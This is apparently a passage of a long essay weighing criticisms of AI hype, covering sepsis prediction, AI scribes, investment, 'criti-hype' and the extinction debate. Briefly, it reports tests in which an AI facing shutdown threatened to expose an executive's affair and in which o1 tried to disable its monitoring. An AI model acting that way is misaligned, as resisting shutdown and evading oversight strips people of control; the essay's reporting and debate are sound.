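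Epic had reported AUC values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The 2021 study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospitalisations and found 0.63. At the score that triggered an alert, the model caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts. Later tests elsewhere gave similar results, which *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools at 0.65.

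In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The first version of the tool also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could partly "predict" sepsis in patients whom doctors were already treating. A hospital that saw only the headline figure could not have known this.

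*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* puts IBM's Watson for Oncology in the same class, because IBM publicised agreement with specialists of up to 96% while a Korean study found 48.9%. That comparison is weaker, since IBM's figure was for lung cancer and the Korean one was for colon cancer. A simpler case is Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said independent testing on general-purpose content had found it 53% accurate.

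In 2026 the argument extended to AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Ontario's auditor general reported that products from all 20 vendors the province had approved showed at least one fault in testing. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, products from more than half of the vendors recorded incorrect medical information, such as the wrong medication, and products from 45% fabricated content. The news channel CP24 (2026) reported that some notes recommended therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned in the simulated recordings. Physicians objected that they are supposed to check the notes anyway. One physician, Henry Li, added in JMIR that the tests dated from 2024.

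Newer products still make mistakes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the three products described physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultation was by telephone.

Fox and colleagues then tested their own method by having an AI model review a list of possible errors. The model upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Doctors' own notes would not pass a demanding standard either. One vendor's comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, reported fabricated content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes.

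Raji and colleagues hoped that measuring whether a system works would ground the debate in evidence that is hard to dispute. It does when a detector is right about half the time. But for a scribe that saves time and gets some notes wrong, people first have to agree on which errors matter and how many to tolerate, and those are partly questions about values.

### Replacing workers with something no better

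A system can also do economic harm by working only moderately well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that displaces workers without much improving productivity or the quality of service. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone service as examples.

Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also cuts costs, which can lead to lower prices, more spending and new jobs elsewhere. Suppose a supermarket pays its cashiers $1.00 for each customer they serve. Machines that cost 95 cents per customer would replace the cashiers and save only 5 cents, leaving almost nothing to pass on to shoppers. Machines that cost 10 cents would replace the same cashiers but save 90 cents, which could pay for a good deal of other work.

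The so-so machine at least does the job, whereas the writer Cory Doctorow argues that AI can't. He says a salesman can still convince your boss to fire you and replace you with it. Bender and Hanna make a related argument in *The AI Con*, and Morris lists losing jobs to systems that perform worse than the people they replaced as a typical worry of the Denial narrative.

A company can profit from choosing worse work if somebody else bears the cost. Suppose a customer call costs a company $8 with a human agent and $3 with a chatbot. The chatbot's poorer answers lose the company $2 in business and waste $6 worth of the caller's time. The company comes out $3 ahead and the caller $6 behind, so together they lose $3, not counting the agent's lost wages. The boss in this example hasn't fallen for a sales pitch. A boss who has may eventually notice the mistake, but a company that passes the cost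 to its customers has no reason to stop unless those customers can go elsewhere.

People who depend on a public agency usually can't avoid using its system when the system doesn't work. Raji and colleagues report that a governor of Indiana continued a $1.4 billion project to automate welfare decisions even though denials of applications rose by 54%.

Doctorow's premise is less generally true than it was. The best AI agent of November 2026 could do about two in five projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional's standard, so an employer who chose carefully which work to hand over might lose nothing in quality. Better AI would give the caller in the example better answers, but it would not help the human agent, who would then have lost the job to a system that works.

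### Investment that may not pay

Another version of the argument is that the harm is financial. If companies spend enormous sums on data centres in the belief that AI will soon do most work, and it doesn't, then savers and lenders lose money, and the sums spent could have paid for something else. Marcus published a post in 2024 titled "Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) adds that inflated claims also harm science by leading researchers and their funders to favour some directions over others.

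Shares tied to AI did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), wrote that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

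This gives some support to the view that investors had paid too much, but very little to the view that AI doesn't work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were still rising that month. Prices had reached a record two years after Marcus wrote that a collapse might be imminent, so even if he turns out to be right about a bubble, he was early.

A technology can work and still lose money for its investors. Many investors in Britain's railways lost their money in the 1840s although the trains ran. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition may push prices down until customers keep most of the benefit. A critic who cites a fall in share prices as evidence of technical failure would have to show that revenue disappointed because the systems couldn't do the work, and not because they were cheap, slow to spread or financed with too much debt.

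### Whether AI can be both useless and harmful

Morris complains that critics call AI ineffective and also warn of its hasty adoption. This objection is convincing only if buyers avoid systems that don't work. Critics can reply that buyers adopt systems based on what they believe the systems can do, and Thais argues that the public is more exposed to dangerous technology when people overestimate its abilities.

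Ontario's purchase of AI scribes is good evidence for this reply. The accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A vendor with a poor product could therefore have scored very well. Public buyers who ask about performance may not learn much. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for these buyers and found claims such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. Buyers sometimes know the results and go ahead anyway. New York's transit authority continued with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

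Calling a system both useless and harmful is therefore not a contradiction. Morris's objection is stronger against critics who say that AI is useless to nearly everybody, because many users can judge for themselves whether it is useful. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Morris cites AI scribes as a success because they give doctors more time with their patients. A doctor interviewed by JMIR said that his scribe got him home half an hour earlier.

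That doctor knows when he gets home, but he is less likely to notice if one note in a hundred leaves out an allergy, which would harm the patient. Wide adoption is therefore decent evidence of benefits that users can see, but poor evidence that errors are under control when they are rare or affect other people. Similarly, Morris's observation that software companies now encourage or require AI coding tools shows what managers believe, but the results on repaired benchmarks are stronger evidence that the managers are right.

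### What happens when the system improves

A critic who objects to a system only because it fails has no objection left once it works. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems, in a test on 227,091 patient encounters. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so the gap between the vendor's claim and the outside test had closed.

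Part of the earlier criticism still holds. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUROC of 0.89 at another group of hospitals, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most of the people in their study had gone home from the emergency department without being admitted, and a model can achieve a high overall AUROC by giving such people low scores. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts save lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, so the 2021 criticism still applied to their patients.

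Some critics still cite old failures after the technology has moved on. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that rigorous research mostly shows AI systems failing "profoundly at even basic tasks" in many cases, and cited Raji and colleagues. But Raji and colleagues had chosen their cases because they were failures, and the cases ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Their own argument has also dated in one respect. In 2022 they called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", because it assumes the industry can get AI to carry out whatever objective people give it. Agents now solve nearly every task on a hard programming benchmark, which makes that dismissal much harder to repeat, although it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

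Conceptually impossible tasks are the exception. If a person's face carries no information about whether they will commit crimes, a more powerful model won't find any.

But recognising a face is possible, and critics of facial recognition have long disagreed about whether its errors or its accuracy should worry people more. The ACLU's test of Rekognition and the arrest of Williams both involved errors, as did *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Thais credits that study with pushing the companies to improve their products, which is what a critique of errors should achieve.

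Others did not want facial recognition improved. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had no reason to help build software that would make it easier for the police to identify and watch them. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a ban on the technology in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), chiefly because of what governments could do with a tool that tracks people cheaply wherever they go.

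Errors won't vanish as quickly as you would expect from the makers' accuracy figures. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A search through 10 million photographs would return about ten wrong people. If the makers cut the error rate tenfold while the police built a database ten times as large, each search would still return about ten wrong people. Someone in Williams's position would be no safer, and the police could now look for anyone among 100 million photographs.

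Critics can consistently make both objections, saying that the software harms innocent people when it errs and threatens everyone's privacy when it works. But the two objections call for different rules. A minimum accuracy standard would answer the complaint about Williams's arrest, at least if the standard accounted for the size of the database. For Hassein it would make matters worse, because systems that met it would be better at finding the people he wanted to protect.

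## The view that warnings of danger repeat the sellers' claims

In objecting to accurate facial recognition, Hassein could safely assume that the software can be accurate, because outsiders could test it. Other critics have taken a company's word for what its product can do and then described how terrible the results would be. In his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this habit *criti-hype*, meaning criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

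### Vinsel's complaint

Vinsel describes critics who repeat the sellers' claims of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks. He writes that it is "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes", a passage Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. These critics add to the hype, because people who would discount an advertisement may believe the same claims from a critic.

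Vinsel's examples include Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which features Tristan Harris, a former Google employee. Taylor Owen, who hosts the podcast Machines Like Us and agrees with much of Zuboff's argument, says that she and Harris believe big tech has built a "super weapon" that changes how people think and act. Companies that sell advertising tell their customers something similar, but more cheerfully. In 2020 Cory Doctorow wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that the story that technology is addictive is the "mirror image" of the industry's boasts about shaping behaviour, and that the evidence for it is thin. He blames monopoly instead, which would call for a different remedy. Breaking up a company makes sense if users have nowhere else to go, but it would do less about a working mind-control device, because several smaller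 companies could then use it.

In 2024 Vinsel extended the complaint to the choice of research topics. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises Vinsel's argument that scholars who say they care about suffering keep studying technologies that barely exist. Selwyn sees this in his own field, where academics criticise software that reads pupils' emotions, although hardly any schools use it, while students and teachers struggle every day with badly made platforms. Vinsel wants researchers to start with people's troubles and then look for technology's part in them. That seems sensible for most of a research budget. But if nobody studied a product until it was common, schools would already have signed contracts by the time researchers raised objections. Selwyn accepts that watching for new threats has some value, though he doubts that academic criticism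 has kept emotion-reading software out of classrooms.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried in 2021 that emotion recognition would help governments spot dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma replies that the software can't do this, because people's faces do not reliably reveal what they feel. A law based on Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also support the makers' claim that their products work. Sharma borrows two terms to distinguish "wishful worries" about a mythical technology from the "actual agonies" caused by the real one.

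Campaigners in Europe did better by attacking the claim itself. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act required little more than telling people when a system was reading their emotions. Campaigners argued that the technology had almost no scientific basis, and the final law banned it at work and in education. As Sharma notes, though, the law exempted criminal investigations, so Merkley's concern about the police covers a gap the campaign left. A detector can be dangerous at a protest even if it doesn't work, because people may stay at home if they think it could pick them out, and police who trust it may arrest whoever it picks.

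### Extinction as a sales pitch

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument about AI in 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms already happening, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by software that manages workers, and called the threat to humanity imagined. Hundreds of industry leaders had recently signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Hanna and Bender thought such warnings drew regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios while companies got away with "toothless" voluntary commitments.

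Hanna and Bender also looked at where the evidence came from. Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI said its systems could solve problems that were not in their training data, but outsiders couldn't check this because the company would not describe the data. People who feared rogue machines then cited these papers, which Hanna and Bender called "junk science".

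They still held this position in September 2026, when *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quoted *The AI Con*, which calls boosters and doomers "two sides of the same coin" because both think powerful AI is inevitable. The book calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even "nonexistent". System Malfunction's *a discussion with alex hanna* also quotes Bender as saying that there is "not a lot of daylight" between believing that a super-powerful AI will solve every problem and believing that it will kill everyone.

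A new wave of alarm prompted the reading list. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and that investors who pay such prices expect the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive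 Sales Pitch* (2026), also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks the danger gives such people a reason to keep building, because they believe someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Not everyone on the left agreed. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* that they should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

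Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for outside critics who repeat a company's claims, but Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by the industry. One can test the first accusation by comparing what the critic says with tests of the product, but the accusation that companies use fear to sell AI needs some evidence that fear sells it. Serazio provides a little evidence against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the uses he describes include organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. If fear does sell AI, the buyers are probably investors and governments, since companies don't seem to use it to sell to the public.

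### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A warning that AI could do enormous harm assumes that AI has enormous abilities or soon will.
2. The claim that it has them comes from companies that profit when people believe it.
3. So the warning lends those companies credit that they have not earned.

How far the claim rests on the companies' word depends on the date and the ability in question. In 2023 Hanna and Bender were right that outsiders could not check much of what OpenAI said about GPT-4. By 2026 outsiders had tested a good deal of what AI can do, for example with the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, also published the extinction statement, so it has a stake in the subject too. But anyone who distrusts the Center can dispute the choice of projects or the judges' standards instead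 of guessing at its motives.

These tests don't measure whether an AI system could escape human control. That part of the warning is a forecast, which sellers can exaggerate more easily than a test result. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* for promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. The term fits talk of colonising the stars better than it fits Coxon's warning, which will be plainly right or wrong by about 2030. Marcus (2026) disputes the same forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

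The fear of runaway AI is also older than the companies. At a panel in 2026, the physicist Max Tegmark said Steve Omohundro had predicted almost twenty years earlier that a smart enough AI would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. Seymour notes in Jacobin that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Nobody can have invented the idea to sell ChatGPT, though a company may have found it useful later.

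Warnings may plausibly lend the companies credibility, but none of these critics measures the effect. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) holds that journalists and enthusiasts help to create hype when they repeat exaggerated claims. On that account, repeating a claim is a fault only if the claim is exaggerated. A pharmacist who warns that a painkiller can be fatal in large doses also confirms the maker's claim that it is strong, but that is no reason for the pharmacist to keep quiet.

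### What a motive is worth as evidence

An interested party's word is weak evidence, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Bayes' rule, which says how a new piece of evidence should change a belief, makes the difference clear:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × P(claim made | true) ÷ P(claim made | false)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system can do some task, and the seller announces that it can. If the seller would have said so whether or not it was true, the announcement is not evidence either way, and your estimate stays at 20%. It would fall only if the seller were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't normally have that effect.

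Now suppose an independent laboratory gives the system a test that 90% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones would pass, and the system passes. The ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4 and your estimate is now about 69%. The fact that a salesman made the claim first does not change this result.

Warnings of danger are harder to weigh than boasts because they combine a boast about a system's power with an admission that it may not be safe. A car maker gains from saying that its car is very fast, but gains little from adding that the brakes may not stop it. The sales-pitch theory explains why a company would talk about its systems' power better than it explains why one of its senior researchers would say that the company hasn't yet worked out how to control them. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as an attempt to promote his employer, although former employees who keep shares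 can still profit from a high share price.

Statements by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, show why it helps to consider the motives behind each claim separately. Jones says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In October 2026, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October statement deserves somewhat more weight because a company trying to impress investors would not have volunteered it. But a company trying to calm regulators might have, and measurements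 of research speed would be better evidence than either statement.

Marcus separates the person from the claim better than most. He calls the extinction scenario an absurd fantasy, but he defends Coxon against false statements about how long he worked at Anthropic and against the unsupported charge that he is a Democratic operative. Marcus also distinguishes between what Coxon can testify to and what he can't. Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic make him a good witness to what people there believe, but not an authority on whether humanity will survive.

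### Who gains from what

If having something to gain disqualified people from speaking about AI, few would be left.

| Who | What they can gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, when they claim power | Investment | OpenAI raised a record private funding round although AGI lacks a clear definition (Belsunces Gonçalves) |
| AI companies and their backers, when they claim danger | A moral case for letting careful people build first | Venture capitalists present risky bets as a duty to humanity's future (Belsunces Gonçalves) |
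| Groups that warn of extinction | Political influence and funding | An opponent says effective altruists are putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*) |
| Critics of hype | Book sales and donations | Bender and Hanna's podcast ends with appeals to buy their book and give to Hanna's institute (Bender and Hanna); the campaign group that published Jones asks readers to donate |
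| Academic critics | Grants, citations and book contracts | Vinsel makes this charge against his own profession (Belshaw; NEPC) |

News outlets could also be accused of criti-hype. Vice's technology desk cheerfully admitted that it was often fond of it when introducing a podcast about Vinsel in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

Royalties on *The AI Con* are trivial beside a trillion-dollar listing, so it is reasonable to be more suspicious of Anthropic than of Bender. The evidence is also uneven. The companies' hopes of a listing have been widely reported, while the remark about effective altruists, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, came from a critic on a podcast who gave no figures. Still, the critics have an incentive to keep dismissing claims about AI, because an audience that comes for mockery of AI hype may not stay for an episode about a claim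 that turned out to be true.

### The Sanders panel

Bender and Hanna set out their objections most fully in May 2026, in a podcast about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on "The Existential Threat of AI". Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. They played clips from the panel and stopped them to object, often with jokes and swearing. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had already criticised Sanders in December 2025 for an article in *The Guardian* on the same subject.

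Some of the objections concern evidence. David Krueger, one of the panellists, said that progress in AI had consistently exceeded expectations. Hanna answered that high benchmark scores don't carry over to real work, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data. These were fair doubts about the original SWE-bench, the programming test they were discussing, but they are a much weaker reason to dismiss the progress itself, given how agents have since done on repaired tests and paid projects.

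Tegmark also described a test in which an AI, told that it would be shut down, found evidence of an affair in a company's emails and threatened to expose the executive responsible. Bender replied that Anthropic had merely got its model Claude to write interactive fiction. She was right that nobody was really blackmailed, and that listeners might not have gathered this from Tegmark. But the output could still be dangerous, since a model connected to a real email account could send the same message. Seymour argues similarly in Jacobin that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. But a program can be effective without wanting anything, as chess programs are when they beat nearly everyone who plays them.

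Maréchal and Hanna had a better objection, which was that talk of an AI takeover draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build AI, sell it and connect it to critical systems. Maréchal pointed out that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. Their objection is a good reason to write laws that bind companies and officials, but it does little to show that the danger is unreal, because people can be responsible for a machine they can't control.

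They also argued that discussion of extinction takes up time that legislators need for discrimination and labour rights. Their evidence is mixed. Only one of the nine AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised was about this kind of risk. Hanna's other example was SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that was vetoed. She says it crowded out work on labour protections and copyright. Hanna also complained that Sanders mentioned jobs and data centres only in passing at the panel, but Maréchal had attended an event he held with union leaders a few weeks earlier and was impressed by how well it dealt with workers' interests. Experiments have tested whether such warnings distract the public, but they wouldn't show how a legislature spends its time.

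Some critics of the industry think that debunking hype is a distraction too. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, write that calling a tool hype makes a technical claim, that it can't do what its seller promises, and that getting rid of every such exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems they care about. One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for students whose visas it might cancel. The software will surely flag the wrong people, but its mistakes also frighten everyone else into silence. Employers can likewise use the threat of replacement to hold down wages even if the AI does poorer work. Blix and Glimmer admire Bender and Hanna and agree that talk of mass automation is advertising, but they add that workers hear it as a threat.

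### Warnings that keep the "if"

A speaker can warn about AI without assuming that it is powerful by stating the warning as a conditional, as Weizenbaum did with speech recognition. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a company's account of its latest model.

Speakers don't always keep their warnings conditional. Sanders began his panel by saying that humanity could lose control "if AI becomes smarter than human beings". Moments later he said that the richest people in the world "are now building a runaway train with no brakes". Bender fairly criticized him for moving from a possibility to a fact. Krueger was more careful. He described what AI systems would be able to do "if they're successful", meaning the companies, and added that he didn't know whether they would succeed. He then gave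 a separate forecast, saying he would be surprised if superintelligence took twenty years.

Merkley too could have made his warning conditional, by saying that if emotion recognition ever worked, governments would use it against dissidents. He would then not have endorsed anything in the makers' brochures. Sharma's other objection, that a ban limited to protests would leave job applicants unprotected, would still apply.

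A single probability of extinction, such as Hubinger's, combines the chance that superintelligence arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. A figure just above 10% could mean that superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive within the decade and has a one-in-nine chance of killing everyone, or that it has a one-in-five chance of arriving and even odds of killing everyone if it does. Someone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating AI's prospects would want to lower the chance of arrival, but can do so only if Hubinger gives the two numbers separately.

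Even Maréchal agreed that it would be bad if a superintelligence took control and humanity died out, "but it's not happening, because it's made up". So she and Krueger disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, and knowing who funds whose fellowships does not help answer that question.

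## The view that doubting capability leads people to neglect the risks

Maréchal thinks nobody can build a superintelligence, so she doesn't fear one. If she is wrong, her doubt has stopped her from worrying about a real danger, and people who trust her may not prepare for it either. Several writers have made this complaint about AI's critics in general. They think calling AI fake or feeble gives people an excuse to ignore it.

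### Newton's two camps

The technology journalist Casey Newton made this complaint in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. After a conference in Berkeley on the future of AI, he divided AI's critics into two camps: outsiders, who post on social networks and write newsletters and tend to think AI "is fake and sucks", and people who build or study the systems, who tend to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second camp.

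Newton says the outsiders reason that language models only predict text and don't understand concepts, so they can't become superintelligent. The outsiders also argue that making the models larger has begun to bring smaller gains, and that companies may never find a way around that. They conclude that the products will never earn back what they cost and that the industry will collapse like NFTs, the digital collectibles of the early 2020s. Newton calls this comfort phony because it lets people expect AI to disappear within months, when they should be planning for the possibility that it won't.

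Newton's evidence that AI is real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and a list of uses, such as recreating the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. The number of users has since tripled, to 900 million in February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*. The spending is weaker evidence, as Newton partly admits, because investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector.

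As evidence of the danger, Newton quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That rise alone doesn't show how many of the attempts involved AI. Newton also cited tests of OpenAI's o1 model. When o1 believed it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to switch off the monitoring 5% of the time.

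Newton also accused doubters of focusing on what AI does worst while engineers improve what it does best. Gary Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and by 2023 GPT-4 could answer them all. Marcus told Newton that newer models had probably been trained on his published examples and still got slight variations wrong.

### The replies from Marcus and Karpf

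Marcus was Newton's main example of a doubter. He replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that Newton had attributed to him a view he didn't hold. He thought human-level AI would come, but not soon, and not from language models alone. He would bet a lot that the gains from enlarging those models were shrinking, "but I wouldn’t bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was enough reason to start preparing. He wanted a global treaty, which he expected to take about a decade, and he and Newton both wanted a dedicated AI regulator.

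Marcus's argument for a treaty depends on timing as well as probability. If negotiations take ten years, someone who is certain that human-level AI is twenty years away can wait ten years before starting them, but someone who sees even a small chance of its arriving in ten years should start now. A doubter who admits they could be wrong can therefore want the treaty as soon as a believer does.

Marcus also rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous". A system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and one that makes things up could do terrible harm if an army used it to choose targets. Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn’t say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought that his arguments gave academic respectability to people who do say it. That may be true, but Newton gives no example of anyone who stopped worrying about the risks after reading Marcus.

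In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, accepts more of Newton's case. He admits that he makes "fake and sucks" jokes online and that the models have improved a great deal. He thinks generative AI is very dangerous "specifically because it does not work as-advertised". He distinguishes a technology that works as intended but has unexpected effects on a large scale from one that spreads into important institutions before anyone has fixed its flaws.

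His example is ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported on a privacy debate that began after sensors in a Massachusetts city recorded a loud argument in the street. It was only in 2024 that the paper covered an audit which found that the system wasted New York officers' time. Karpf thinks the reporters had earlier taken the seller's word that it worked. If so, people overlooked a harm because they believed a capability claim, which is the reverse of what Newton fears.

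Karpf makes a similar point about forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Any hospital that took this advice would have run short of radiologists. Karpf is more forgiving of wrong predictions from people with little power, so he is harder on Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose promises can attract billions of dollars or block a public project, than on a pessimist who writes a newsletter. Considering a forecaster's power is a sensible way to decide whom to watch, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a forecast is right.

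Others also objected to the division into two camps. Marcus's *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* quotes the writer Edward Ongweso at length. Ongweso argued that you can't learn which workplaces adopt AI, or why, by asking whether it is "real". In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley offered a fuller classification of skeptics.

### Kagan-Kans on the left

In early 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans made a similar charge against the American left in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He quotes left-leaning publications (*The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*) that describe chatbots as calculators, next-word predictors, plagiarists and pattern processors. He thinks this "autocomplete" view has led much of the intellectual left to treat questions about AI's current and future abilities as settled. The implication,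 he writes, is that "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done" except to persuade people that it is fake.

Kagan-Kans traces the autocomplete view to Emily Bender and the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for programs that string words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender claims that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that better performance could not refute this, because it is a philosophical claim about what meaning is. But many people who repeat it think they are reporting a measurement of what the systems can do.

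He compares them to people who say that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is right, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. "It only predicts the next word" has the same weakness, and it leaves out much of how companies train chatbots. Kelsey Piper explains in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that developers first train a model to continue text from the internet. When she typed a question about who was president in 1880 into GPT-2, which had only this training, it treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued it with invented history. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and finally reward it for answers that are accurate or that users like.

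A chatbot still produces its answer one piece of a word at a time, so Piper seems to go too far in calling the next-word description false. But the description doesn't show how good the answers will be. Piper thinks even AI's opponents should learn this, so they can oppose AI better.

Kagan-Kans also gives reasons for the doubt, some of them sympathetic. Technology companies had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, and their chief executives are building AI while saying it might destroy the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect fast progress have disproportionately moved to companies, which have the computing power. The academics who remain are more doubtful, and readers on the left mostly listen to academics.

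In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk criticizes the serious press in general. He compares AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and describes three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that it won't affect the economy much. He concludes that the sooner people face what is coming, the better their chances of being prepared.

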